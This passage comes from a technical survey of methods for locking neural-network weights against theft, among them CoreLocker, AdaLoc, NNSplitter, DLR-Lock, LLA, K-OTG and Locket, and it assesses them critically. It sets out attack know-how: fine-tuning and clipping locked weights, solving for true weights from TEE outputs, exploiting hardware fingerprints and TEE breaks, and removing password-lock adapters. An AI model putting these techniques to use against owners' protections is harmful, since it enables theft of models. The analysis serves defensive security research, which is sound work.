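Some of the evidence suggests that the attack on AdaLoc was badly run. CoreLocker and AdaLoc lock a network in nearly the same way, yet the attacker did better against CoreLocker with 5,000 images than against AdaLoc with up to 10,000. In the update test, fine-tuning a CoreLocker model on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images gave 76.26% accuracy, whereas AdaLoc's attacker reached 6.1% with up to a fifth of them. A gap that large suggests that the training differed in more than the amount of data, although five times as much data would normally help a lot. The CoreLocker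 results also vary considerably. For VGG-19 with 2,500 images, the average gain was 15.08 points, with a spread of 9.21 over three trials. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of images, but unstable training could have the same effect.

Under either reading, an attacker with 10,000 pictures can exceed 26.6% accuracy, so low accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model is protected.

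The same applies to Deep-Lock's result. A network that starts from encrypted weights this large can hardly train, and an attacker with 5,000 pictures would do far better to discard the weights and train the same design from scratch.

HPNN is the only lock in the first table where the stolen copy seems to have helped a lot. Its 78.53% with 5,000 pictures is 11 to 25 points higher than the results from scratch. The true advantage may be smaller, because *Deep-Lock* quotes the figure without a matching run from random weights, and clean labels would probably raise the best from-scratch result, 67.8%. Some advantage is still plausible, because the only errors in a stolen HPNN model are reversed signs.

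For the other locks, the comparison is less clear. AdvParams's 43.80% with 1,000 pictures is between the accuracies achieved by training from scratch with 500 and 2,500 pictures. NNSplitter's 48.75% with 5,000 is slightly below what training from scratch achieved. To settle this, researchers would have to train the same network from scratch on the same pictures for the same time, which would add very little work to their tests.

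They should also examine small samples more closely, because a stolen model is much more useful to someone with 100 good pictures than to someone with 10,000, who can reach most of the accuracy without it. Of the tests above, only AprilPyone and Kiya's uses as few as 100 pictures. Zhou and colleagues start at 1% of the training data, or 500 pictures for CIFAR-10.

### Deleting or limiting suspicious weights

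Pruning usually deletes a network's smallest weights. It can serve as an attack if the owner has added harmful weights to the network and the attacker manages to delete them.

In the *CoreLocker* paper, Wang and colleagues pruned locked Fashion-MNIST networks. Deleting 20% of the weights gained the attacker nothing, and deleting 40% gained at most 1.04 points. They describe this as a completely robust defence. But CoreLocker locks a network by removing useful weights rather than adding harmful ones, and pruning more weights cannot restore the missing ones. The attack therefore could not have worked, and its failure is little evidence of the lock's strength.

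Pruning is also a poor test of AdvParams. Xue and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the weights, and accuracy never rose above 17.65%. They explain that the altered weights have normal values, so pruning removes good weights along with them. But each change is at least several per cent of the layer's range, and most trained weights lie close to zero, so many altered weights are probably larger than average and would be among the last that pruning deletes.

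Limiting the size of large weights suits these locks better. Zhou and colleagues tried this on NNSplitter, which works by making small weights large. They chose an interval and moved every weight outside it to the nearest end. As they narrowed the interval, accuracy rose to just under 50% because the altered weights did less damage, then fell because the limits also affected normal weights.

Zhou and colleagues count this as resilience. On CIFAR-10, though, the accuracy would be close to five times the chance level, and the attack needs no training, only some labelled pictures to see which interval works best. Fine-tuning an NNSplitter model on 5,000 pictures gave about the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report the two attacks separately, so it is unclear how well an attacker could do by combining them.

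### Attackers who know how the lock works

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only the key, an assumption known as Kerckhoffs's principle. It is sensible for model locks because researchers publish the locking methods and often the code.

Xue and colleagues tested AdvParams this way. Their attacker knew how the lock chooses weights, used the same calculation to guess which ones the owner had changed, and tried to reverse the changes. Accuracy rose to 56.28% on Fashion-MNIST, 62.03% on CIFAR-10 and 63.92% on GTSRB, recovering between 57% and 65% of the accuracy lost to the lock. Xue and colleagues still call this accuracy low and the lock robust. But a CIFAR-10 classifier with 62% accuracy is hard to call useless, since it is right about six times as often as guessing.

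The number of labelled pictures the attacker used was not reported. The owner needed 300 to install the lock. If the attacker needed about as many, starting from the stolen copy saved a lot of labelling, because training from scratch took more than 2,500 pictures to reach 62% in Moser and colleagues' figures.

Zhou and colleagues recognise that attackers could use gradients to find altered weights. They expect NNSplitter to resist this because it searches for all its changes together, while AdvParams picks one weight at a time. Their argument is plausible, but they don't test it.

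The zeros in a file locked with AdaLoc show exactly which weights are missing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say there is no point in hiding the positions. An attacker can learn a little more from the selection rule. If the owner removed the filters with the highest ℓ1-norms, every missing filter in a layer had a higher norm than any remaining filter. An attacker could use this information, though it is far less than knowing the values. Wang and colleagues say that attackers who exploit the selection rule are outside their analysis. They also don't examine what an attacker might learn from the public model that the owner started from.

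The *AdaLoc* paper lists distillation, pruning and added adapters as threats, but it tests AdaLoc only against fine-tuning. For the rest, it says that AdaLoc inherits CoreLocker's analysis. That works for pruning, but there seems to be little to inherit for distillation and adapters, because the *CoreLocker* paper considers only fine-tuning and pruning. Distillation is probably not a serious threat, since a network that imitates a useless model will also be useless. Adapters are a way of fine-tuning and should be tested separately.

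*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) gives some reason for caution. It examines defences that keep part of a network in a trusted execution environment and, like weight keys, leave the rest exposed. It tested existing schemes against two established attacks and found exploitable weaknesses. It proposes training the layers that learn from private data separately from the public pre-trained model. In CoreLocker and AdaLoc, by contrast, the exposed 95% of the weights come from the same training as the secret 5%.

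### Millions of years on a supercomputer

Both papers by Wang and colleagues make the much stronger claim that restoring a locked network is extremely complex, and that the IBM Summit supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. This estimate is about the position-swapping lock in *Chaotic Weights* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

Their lock treats each layer as a grid of small filters, and moves the filter in row *x* and column *y* to a new place:

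(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*), with both numbers reduced modulo *S*.

Here *S* is the size of the square area that the lock scrambles, and the owner repeats the move τ times. In a 4 × 4 grid, counting from zero, the filter at (0, 2) moves to (2, 4), which wraps around to (2, 0). The key lists the locked layers and the values of τ and *S* for each.

The number of possible keys multiplies with each locked layer. With 100 settings per layer and 20 locked layers, an attacker who tries every key would have 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, to search, which could take millions of years. This estimate assumes that the attacker has to find the owner's exact key and cannot tell when a key is partly correct.

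CoreLocker and AdaLoc remove values instead of swapping them, and guessing the removed values exactly would be even harder. A CoreLocker key for a ResNet-18 contains at least 560,000 numbers. With 32 bits per number, the total number of possible keys has about 5.4 million digits, so no computer could try them all.

An attacker can use any values that work, not just the owner's, so the number of possible values is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the number of ways to set them has more than 100 million digits, yet AprilPyone and Kiya trained one in 200 passes through CIFAR-10. Training follows the gradient towards better weights instead of trying combinations one by one, and a great many combinations work well.

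NNSplitter's key, which stores one number for several hundred slightly different weights, is direct evidence that a network can do without its exact values.

The difficulty of replacing a weight key therefore depends on how much data and computing power it takes to train a substitute, and hardly at all on the number of possible keys. The fine-tuning tests are an attempt to measure this difficulty.

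### Weights that resist training

If fine-tuning is the main threat, an owner could try to make the network itself hard to train. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* describes DLR-Lock, a keyless method that does this for language models.

Its developers at Apple define this kind of lock by two conditions. Let *f* be the original model and *g* the altered one. On any task, *g*'s error may exceed *f*'s by no more than a small tolerance ε. The second condition concerns *C*(*g* → *p*), the cost in GPU-hours of training *g* to a performance *p* on a new task. It has to satisfy

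*C*(*g* → *p*) ≥ κ · *C*(*f* → *p*),

where κ is greater than 1. If κ is 10 and adapting the original takes 5 GPU-hours, adapting the altered model must take at least 50. *C* is the cost of the cheapest method available to the attacker, including any failed attempts to find suitable settings. The attacker knows how the lock works, but has far less money than it would take to train or distil a comparable model from scratch.

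Researchers could test usage locks in a similar way by comparing *C*(locked copy → *p*) with the effort needed to reach *p* from random or public weights, using the same data each time. If starting from the locked copy takes at least as much effort, the stolen copy has not helped the attacker reach *p*.

It is hard to make a working network difficult to train. An owner could divide one layer's weights by 1,000 and multiply the next layer's by 1,000. If the layers have a ReLU between them and no biases, the output stays the same, but training becomes slow because the network is extremely sensitive to small changes in the first layer. However, an attacker can see the imbalance in the file and reverse it. The Apple researchers also used optimisation, itself a form of training, to search for weights that resist training. They tested 29 penalty strengths at three learning rates on a small network.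 None of the runs succeeded, even though the rescaling trick shows that such weights exist.

DLR-Lock changes the network's structure instead. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes every token (a word or part of a word) separately. DLR-Lock replaces this block with a long chain of thin layers:

*h*ᵢ₊₁ = *h*ᵢ + αᵢ *U*ᵢ σ(*V*ᵢ · norm(*h*ᵢ)).

The matrix *V*ᵢ reduces the signal from *d* numbers to a much smaller *r*, σ is a simple function such as ReLU, *U*ᵢ expands the result back to *d* numbers, and αᵢ is a trained multiplier. If *d* = 1,024 and *r* = 32, the two matrices together have 65,536 weights. A block of 9.4 million weights can therefore become a chain of about 140 such layers without making the model bigger.

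A program that only runs the model can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer's. A program that trains the model needs those values again to calculate gradients, so it must store them for the whole chain or recompute them. The owner builds the chains by first training each one to imitate the block it replaces, then training them all together until the model's output probabilities match the original's.

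### What the training lock costs

The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights. The altered version matched the original on one of seven standard benchmarks and scored between 1.2 and 5.2 percentage points lower on the others. For example, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. The losses were smaller when the researchers trained the models themselves and then locked them using the same data.

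The slowdown is greater for shorter texts. In an 8-billion-weight model with chains of 143 layers, reading a text of 32,768 tokens took 1.22 times as long as before, and reading the same number of tokens in texts of 1,024 each took 2.35 times as long, even with software written specially for the chains. Chains of 35 layers reduced these figures to 1.04 and 1.24, but shorter chains also weaken the lock.

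To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned both versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text at four learning rates. At the highest rate, training failed completely for the altered model but not for the original. The altered model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its lowest error as the original needed to reach that same error. It also had to compute its intermediate values twice, which adds a third to the work, so adapting it took at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much computation. It took 109 times as many GPU-hours, but that ratio includes the effect of slow software, which an attacker could partly improve.

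These ratios are for direct fine-tuning, whereas the definition covers every method. The researchers also tried freezing the chains, adding adapters and converting the chains back into ordinary blocks, but none of these allowed adaptation with little compute. Conversion is the most worrying because it takes about as much compute as installing the lock, and an attacker who did it once could share the converted model with everyone else.

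### Combining the two kinds of lock

An owner could in principle install these chains and then remove some of their weights to serve as an access key. An attacker would have to repair the model by fine-tuning, and each training step would take more compute.

How much this helps depends on whether the attacker is short of compute or labelled data. If repairing an image classifier takes one GPU-hour, multiplying that time by 6.4 or even 109 is unlikely to stop anyone. In that case the attacker's shortage of labelled data protects the owner, and DLR-Lock does not increase that shortage. For a large language model whose repair would take 1,000 GPU-hours, the same factors raise the total to between 6,400 and 109,000 GPU-hours, which could well make the theft pointless.

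Authorised updates would need more memory too. AdaLoc trains only the weights in the key, but the intermediate values in a chain must still be stored even when its other weights are frozen. The owner could avoid this by updating the original model and building new chains from it. That would change nearly all the weights in the chains, so users would have to download most of the model again, which AdaLoc is supposed to prevent.

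A small key might also no longer disable the model. In a chain, the signal *h*ᵢ passes around each thin layer as well as through it, so removing a few weights from one layer leaves most of the signal intact. The owner might need a key larger than 5% to bring the model down to chance level. An attacker might also convert the chains back into ordinary blocks with the damage still in them, and then would only have to deal with the usage lock. To find out whether combining the locks is worthwhile, researchers would have to compare the data and computing power needed to repair a model with both locks against those needed for a model with only the usage lock.

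## Storing, replacing and revoking keys

Once a program has used a weight key to unlock a model in ordinary memory, the user can save a copy that needs no key. An owner who doesn't fully trust a customer, or the customer's employees and computers, needs a way to let the customer run the model without revealing the key.

### Running a model with a hidden key

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect the key. On a phone, it splits the memory into a normal world, which the operating system and ordinary apps use, and a secure world that only approved programs can read. Some server TEEs protect a whole virtual machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran a particular program. An owner can ask for this statement before sending the key.

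Zhou and colleagues leave most of the calculation in the normal world. For each layer, the normal world multiplies the input *x* by the locked weights *W*′, and the secure world adds a correction for the altered ones:

*Wx* = *W*′*x* + (*W* − *W*′)*x*.

The arrangement comes from *ShadowNet* (2020), which runs the heavy layers on fast but untrusted hardware and restores the results inside the TEE.

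NNSplitter's correction takes very little computation. On a 32 × 32 picture, each altered weight is used in at most 1,024 multiplications, so correcting 275 weights takes at most 282,000 multiplications, compared with roughly half a billion for the whole ResNet-18.

AdaLoc's secure program must do 5% of the multiplications, or 9.75% if the key consists of whole filters and their outgoing connections. If the secure world runs on a processor core 20 times slower than the chip that does the rest, each picture in the 9.75% case takes 0.90 + 20 × 0.0975 = 2.85 times as long as on the fast chip alone. Moving data between the secure world and the fast chip at every layer adds more time.

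The data that the secure world returns could also reveal the true weights. The attacker that Zhou and colleagues describe can copy data out of ordinary memory, and could therefore see each layer's input and its corrected output. Each output value is a sum of known inputs multiplied by unknown weights, so it gives the attacker a linear equation. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and one 32 × 32 output grid provides up to 1,024 equations, so a few images should be enough to work out the filter's true weights.

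A designer can prevent this by adding secret random numbers *r* to the input before it leaves the TEE. The normal world then computes *W*′(*x* + *r*), and the secure world subtracts the precomputed *W*′*r* before adding the correction. Each query needs new random numbers, so this protection takes more time and memory. Zhou and colleagues don't discuss these details.

### How much memory a key needs

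The table shows how much space keys of different kinds take up, for comparison with the roughly 10 MB of secure memory on a phone:

| Model and key | Numbers in the key | At 32 bits | At 16 bits | Whole model at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, NNSplitter | 275 positions and one value | 1.1 kB | 1.1 kB | 22 MB |
| 60 million weights, 5% | 3 million | 12 MB | 6 MB | 120 MB |
| 60 million weights, 9.75% | 5.9 million | 23 MB | 12 MB | 120 MB |
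| 8 billion weights, 5% | 400 million | 1.6 GB | 0.8 GB | 16 GB |
| 8 billion weights, 9.75% | 780 million | 3.1 GB | 1.6 GB | 16 GB |

The AdaLoc rows count only values, since the positions are no secret and can stay in ordinary memory.

For a network with 60 million weights, about the size of ResNet-152, the 5% key fits into 10 MB only at 16 bits. Even then, little room is left, because the secure world also has to hold the values it is working on. One of the network's larger layers produces about 800,000 values for a standard 224 × 224 picture, which take up 3.2 MB at 32 bits.

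Wang and colleagues suggest a smaller key for simple tasks, but that would also weaken the lock, as it did in the CoreLocker tests.

A better solution may be to store the key encrypted in ordinary memory and decrypt one layer's share at a time inside the TEE. The largest layer of a ResNet-152 has about 2.4 million weights, so its share is less than 1 MB even if the key stores 32 bits for each of 9.75% of the weights. But the TEE would have to decrypt the whole key again for every query or batch of queries.

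This doesn't help much with an 8-billion-weight model on a phone, because the phone would still have to decrypt and process hundreds of millions of secret values for each query. Server TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine have far more memory, but not all chips that run large models have one. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compares ten AI chips, of which only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200, had a TEE.

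Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a new key containing 5% of the weights of an 8-billion-weight model takes 64 seconds to download at 16 bits per weight, while the whole model takes 21 minutes. NNSplitter's tiny key doesn't save this time after full fine-tuning, because the rest of the network changes too. AdaLoc's key is thousands of times larger because it also has to contain the update.

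### A new key for every version

After an update, AdaLoc customers can keep their locked file but still need a new key, even though the title of Wang and colleagues' paper calls the scheme "re-key-free".

Wang and colleagues recommend re-keying after each update, so that nobody can use an exposed key on later versions. Key-only training already does this to some extent, because it produces new key values. The protection depends on how much those values change. An old key doesn't provide a skill that a later update adds, but if the owner only refreshes the model with a week's new pictures, the old key still opens a version that is probably almost as good as the new one.

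The old key also still opens the old version. Other weight keys require the matching old file, but AdaLoc's locked file stays the same across versions, so somebody who steals the newest locked copy can open the first version with a key that leaked years ago.

### When a licence ends or a key leaks

Suppose a customer's licence ends after the tenth update. The owner stops sending them new keys, which takes no extra work and doesn't affect other customers. But if the former customer has the tenth key in readable form, they can keep using the tenth version indefinitely. AdaLoc can't prevent this, although a contract can forbid it.

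The former customer can also fine-tune the tenth version without restoring anything first. From then on, the lock protects only what the owner adds in later updates, and a customer with suitable data may be able to reproduce some of those additions. The same is true for anyone who obtains a leaked key. Locking the next version differently doesn't help, since the leaked key already unlocks a complete version.

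A TEE can let the model's owner revoke a key. The program inside the TEE could stop running the model after a certain date, or require daily permission from the owner's server. Daily permission requires a connection, so it doesn't work for a fully disconnected installation. An expiry date requires a clock that the customer can't turn back, and the TEE must be able to detect whether somebody has replaced its records with an older copy.

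Wang and colleagues leave revocation to future work. They also assume the storage channel for the key is secure, so their experiments don't cover a leaked key.

### Separate keys for each customer

Every AdaLoc customer with the same version holds the same values. The owner can encrypt them separately for each customer, and Wang and colleagues recommend public-key cryptography for this. They also mention a master key that governs parts of the access key, which would simplify distribution. This master key could decrypt the values but, unlike *Deep-Lock*'s, can't generate them, because they come from training. An owner with 1,000 customers could publish one encrypted 12 MB update and send each customer only the 32-byte key needed to decrypt it.

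Encryption protects the key on its way to the customers, but they all end up with the same key. If one customer publishes it, anyone can use it to unlock every customer's copy of the network, and the owner can't tell who published it.

An owner might try to solve this by removing different filters for each customer, drawing 5% at random from the top 10% each time. The trouble is that the locked files then fill in each other's gaps. Each filter in the top 10% has an even chance of being missing from any one file. With four files, the share missing from all of them is

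10% × (½)⁴ ≈ 0.6%.

CoreLocker's weaker free versions were missing about as much and still partly worked, so four customers who combined their locked files, or a thief who had four of them, could build a similar model without any key. Updates would also require more training, because each customer's file would have different frozen weights and the owner would have to train a separate key for each.

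Keeping the same positions and marking the values is safer. If a layer is missing 25 filters, the owner can put them back into the gaps in any order, as long as their normalisation values and the next layer's connections move with them. This doesn't change the network's outputs if the layer feeds only the next one. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orders, enough to give every customer a different one. If a key appeared online, the order of its filters would show which customer it came from, but a thief could shuffle them again before publishing the key.

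*CHIP*'s passports come closer to true individual keys, but each licensee needs a different copy of the model.

### Dividing a key among several parties

An owner may not want any one person to be able to unlock a model. As future work, Wang and colleagues propose threshold sharing, which would require a minimum number of parties to cooperate to use the key. They describe sharing the key's indices, but the indices are not secret, so the parties would have to share the values.

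Simply cutting the key into pieces works badly. If five people each hold a fifth of a key that contains 5% of the network, four of them together lack only 1% of the network. The Vision Transformer in the CoreLocker tests kept most of its accuracy with that much missing.

A proper threshold scheme gives away nothing until enough parties take part. Suppose the secret is the number 42 and any two of three people should be able to recover it:

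1. The owner chooses a random number, say 17, and forms the line *f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x*, with all results reduced modulo 101.
2. The three people receive *f*(1) = 59, *f*(2) = 76 and *f*(3) = 93.
3. Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the secret. From the first two, it is 2 × 59 − 76 = 42.

A single share fits every possible secret from 0 to 100 equally well. But each share is as large as the secret, so sharing a 12 MB key would give each person 12 MB. The owner can instead encrypt the weight values and divide only the 32-byte decryption key. In either case, the machine that unlocks the model holds all the values and needs as much protection as before.

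### Tying a model to a device

A leaked key does less harm if it works on only one device. HPNN ties the key to a device with secret bits in a special chip, and *Authority Backdoor* does so with a patch that a physical circuit is meant to generate. Clifford and colleagues looked for ways to do this with existing hardware.

Their hard locks encrypt or rearrange all the weights with a key that the device computes from its own characteristics, called its fingerprint. The owner doesn't have to send or store a key. They propose three kinds of fingerprint:

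- A clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics card takes to repeat a series of additions. It contains at most 20 bits.
- A finite-precision fingerprint comes from the tiny rounding errors in a series of calculations. These differ between types of card and between software versions.
- A memory fingerprint comes from the random-looking state of a chip's memory when it is switched on. It can contain more than 256 bits and can identify a single device, but Clifford and colleagues say it requires firmware support that is still missing.

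In the tests, a ResNet-18 kept its 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the right fingerprint and fell to 10% with a wrong one. The program decrypted the weights only when it loaded the model, which took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time with unoptimised code. This time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the same code would need 4 to 32 minutes for 8 billion weights.

An attacker without the device can try every fingerprint. With ordinary encryption, wrong guesses are easy to rule out because they produce weights with an obviously unnatural distribution. Clifford and colleagues offer two methods that make wrong results look like normal weights, so the attacker has to run the network to test each guess. One method shuffles the weights, and the other converts them to evenly distributed numbers before encrypting them. For the small ResNet-18, testing a guess takes 0.3 seconds with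 ordinary encryption, 2.7 seconds with shuffling and 1.3 seconds with conversion followed by encryption.

A 20-bit fingerprint has about a million possible values. Trying them all would take 3.6 days of processor time with ordinary encryption and 33 days with shuffling, which 100 processor cores could finish in about 8 hours. Larger models would take longer to test. With 256 bits, the search is infeasible.

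The clock fingerprint has a more basic weakness, which is that cards of the same type share it. An RTX 3090 even has the same one as an RTX A6000. An attacker who buys or rents a matching card doesn't have to guess the fingerprint, and Clifford and colleagues print those of several common cards in their paper. They acknowledge that none of their methods provides security on its own. Their locks also don't protect against somebody with physical access to the authorised device, because the device decrypts the model into ordinary memory.

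A new driver, a small chip revision or an ageing component may change the fingerprint and lock out honest users.

### Locks that only slow people down

Clifford and colleagues also describe soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. AI chips differ in the number formats they can process quickly and in whether they can skip weights that are zero. The owner fine-tunes the model to work in one format and fail in another, by minimising

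error(authorised format) + λ · (ε − error(other format))².

The second part pushes the error in the other format towards a high target ε, which was 5 in the tests.

A ResNet-18 dropped from 93% to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the other format involved deleting the smallest 25% of the weights. Changing the number format gave weaker results. A ResNet-18 locked to 32-bit numbers still scored 25% in an 8-bit format, two and a half times chance. An attempt to allow one 8-bit format and block another failed because authorised users lost 41 percentage points of accuracy, only 6 fewer than other users lost.

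An attacker can also imitate the authorised format in software. Doing so roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. That slowdown may deter a company serving a stolen model to millions of people, but is unlikely to deter someone using it privately. In some cases, retraining with the original data restored most of the accuracy. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes removed much of the lock without any training.

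### How secure the hardware is

A key stored in a TEE is only as safe as the TEE itself, and researchers have broken several TEEs since 2025. KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers in 2025 with a device that cost less than 50 euros and sat between the processor and the memory. Schneier describes TEE.fail, another cheap attack from that autumn, which defeated the latest protections from three chipmakers but also required control of the operating system.

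*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a device that makes a server keep reading old data after the processor has tried to replace it. The memory encryption keeps the data secret but can't show whether it is current. A TEE that can't distinguish old data from new might also fail to detect that a licence has ended. On Intel's TDX system, the researchers could also forge attestations. A key owner who relied on a forged attestation could send the key to a machine that doesn't protect it.

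Chipmakers don't promise protection against these attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out a fix, saying that physical attacks are outside the scope of its system. Intel (2025) takes a similar position on its memory encryption, but says an optional mode on newer processors gives extra protection against some of these attacks. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the weakness behind the 2025 attacks requires changes to the processor hardware, and machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack because the attacker has to install a device.

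This is reassuring for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider, but less so for a model owner, because the person the owner wants to keep away from the key may own the server. A customer who runs a licensed model in their own building can open the machine at any time. Intel advises anyone who relies on a TEE to find out how well its location is protected, and says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. A model owner could therefore send keys only to approved data centres, but this would exclude customers who want to run the model themselves.

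Guarding the building doesn't stop attacks that use only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's system that lets a malicious cloud operator read protected memory. Sending the key is also risky. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of linking an attestation to a network connection, and that none prevented attacks in which the client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a different machine.

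Phones are harder to guard because whoever holds one has physical access to it. SecurityBrief UK reports that researchers at Ledger, which sells hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, broke the basic security of a phone with a MediaTek processor in 45 seconds over USB, recovered its PIN and decrypted its storage. The flaw affects only some Android phones, and the report doesn't show that the same method would reveal a model key in the secure world. But if the same weight key unlocks the model on every phone, an attacker needs to extract it from only one.

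## Locks for language and image-generating models

All the AdaLoc tests, including those on language, used classifiers. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation and leave models that generate text or follow instructions for future work. They expect the abilities of such models to be spread more widely over the weights, which might make the key smaller or less stable.

Other researchers have designed locks for language and image-generating models, but few of these locks use a weight key. In the rest, the key sets switches in a chip, unscrambles the model's final internal values, selects an add-on set of weights, or serves as input to extra layers in an image generator.

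### No single chance level

A language model's chance level depends on the test. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options, but close to 0% on mathematics problems where the model must write a number. A model that refuses to answer scores 0% on both, so a score below chance may only mean that the model refused.

Researchers also use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every correct next token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. Guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 128,000. A model with a much lower perplexity can still write nonsense, so 128,000 isn't a useful threshold for a lock.

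A lock may also destroy one ability and spare another, so researchers need to test several tasks. Large models can tolerate a lot of damage. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which removing a quarter of the layers from Llama2-13B lowered its performance only slightly. It cites another in which suppressing six outliers (abnormally large values) in Llama-7B did more harm than deleting hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. A lock could therefore work with very few weights if the owner picks the right ones.

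### Updates as adapters

Developers often update large models with adapters, the pairs of small matrices *B* and *A* described earlier. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only these matrices and freezes the layer's own weights *W*.

If *B* is the column (2, 1) and *A* is the row (0.1, 0, −0.3), their product changes a 2 × 3 layer by (0.2, 0, −0.6) in the first row and (0.1, 0, −0.3) in the second. Here five numbers describe six changes, but the saving is far greater in a layer with millions of weights. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) point out in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* that an owner can train, store and swap adapters separately while the base model stays the same.

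A LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-weight model often contains far fewer numbers than the 400 million in an AdaLoc key.

### LLA: a shuffle inside the chip

LLA locks a language model by shuffling values in one of its blocks. Each block contains a small network that expands a token's values into a longer list, applies a simple function, and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix to shorten the list. The owner rearranges the rows of this matrix, and a circuit in the chip rearranges the longer list to match.

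Suppose the values are (5, 0, 1, 2) and the weights for one output are (2, 7, 1, 3), which gives 10 + 0 + 1 + 6 = 17. The owner stores the weights as (7, 3, 2, 1). With the right key, the chip reorders the values to (0, 2, 5, 1), and the result is 17 again. Without the key, the result is 35 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 39.

Li and colleagues look for the values that produce outliers, because shuffling randomly chosen ones would do little harm. They run sample inputs through the model, find output features more than five times as large as average, and trace them back to the values that contribute most. They choose the first block in which such outliers appear.

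This creates a new weakness, because an attacker could concentrate on the few values that matter most. The program therefore applies a rotation before the shuffle to spread the large values over all the protected positions. For two positions, the rotation could turn (8, 0) into about (5.7, 5.7). The owner builds the opposite rotation into the stored weights, so authorised users get the original output.

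The chip shuffles the values in groups of 16, and each group needs 56 switches with one key bit each. A 7,168-bit key therefore controls 128 groups, or 2,048 values, and adds less than 0.1% to the number of calculations.

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four Minitron models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The unlocked models scored 54.6–65.2% on MMLU, and the right key preserves these scores by construction. They also plotted average results over ten random wrong keys, and described the models as unusable with wrong keys at every key length. In the same plots, HPNN's sign changes caused only slight damage in most settings. They ran the tests on an ordinary graphics card because the chip is still a design.

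The owner has to trust the chip's maker and the hardware that stores the key, and customers have to buy chips with the extra circuit.

Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who can query a working copy of the model and use gradients to search for the shuffle. The best attacks put up to 86% of the values back in place when the lock covered 256 of them, but at most 38% when it covered 8,192. Each run stopped after two hours, though, and a real thief could continue for weeks.

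The thief also doesn't need the owner's shuffle. In the smallest Minitron, locking 2,048 values alters about 6.3 million weights, or 0.15% of the model, and the thief could train replacements for just those weights. Li and colleagues say that training with a wrong key can take more computation than starting from scratch, but they report no test of this, and it seems unlikely with so few weights to replace. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power might replace the whole block by distillation. If the owner started from a public model and fine-tuning changed it only a little, the thief could also try copying that block from the public version.

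### K-OTG: scrambling the last hidden state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) acts at the output end of the model. It scrambles the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes a score for each possible next token. The scramble reorders the numbers, flips some of their signs and applies three reflections. Each step is reversible, and the program generates a new scramble for each request.

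Khan also trains an adapter on two versions of every example. If the prompt begins with the right key, the model learns to give the normal answer; otherwise, it learns to write a fixed marker that means "blocked". General questions, programming and mathematics each have a separate key.

| | Llama 3.2 3B: original | With key | No key | Qwen2.5 1.5B: original | With key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
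| Summaries (overlap with a reference, 0 to 1) | 0.059 | 0.257 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.265 | 0 |
| School mathematics (% right) | 94.4 | 66.7 | 0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 25.9 | 31.1 | 1,250,000 | 24.5 | 29.8 | 988,000 |

Each test used about 20 examples, so the differences between the original and the keyed models are very uncertain. The summaries improved because of the extra training, not the lock. In Llama, the right key unlocked a task 93–96% of the time, while a key for another kind of task unlocked it at most 8% of the time. The scrambling code made both models about 40% slower.

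The zeros give little information about the model, because without a key the program returns the marker instead of generating an answer, so any model would score zero. The perplexities are more informative, since Khan ran the model to measure them. Llama's is almost ten times as high as uniform guessing would give, which means that the scrambled model assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

Khan says the method assumes nobody can bypass the scrambling step, so whoever runs the server has to be trustworthy. For authorised users, the answers stayed identical when Khan changed the scramble, so the program must be undoing it completely before the final layer. A thief who has the files could probably delete the scrambling and unscrambling steps and keep a working final layer. The adapter would still be trained to write the marker, but further training on a few examples can undo this kind of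 password lock.

*Identity Lock* (2025) also relies on such training. It fine-tunes models to answer only when the prompt contains secret wake words, and tests this on six open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The wake words are meant to protect a customer if their login key for an online model leaks while the customer's weights stay with the provider.

### Locket: an adapter that refuses

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) locks individual features, so that a company could sell mathematics or programming as paid extras to a chatbot. Each feature has its own adapter, trained to make the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the company attaches the adapters for the features the customer hasn't paid for.

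Locket has no secret key. Its adapters are the locks, and removing them unlocks the model. Customers therefore have no password to share, but the design gives no protection if the base model leaks. The company has to run the model on its own servers and check each customer's account.

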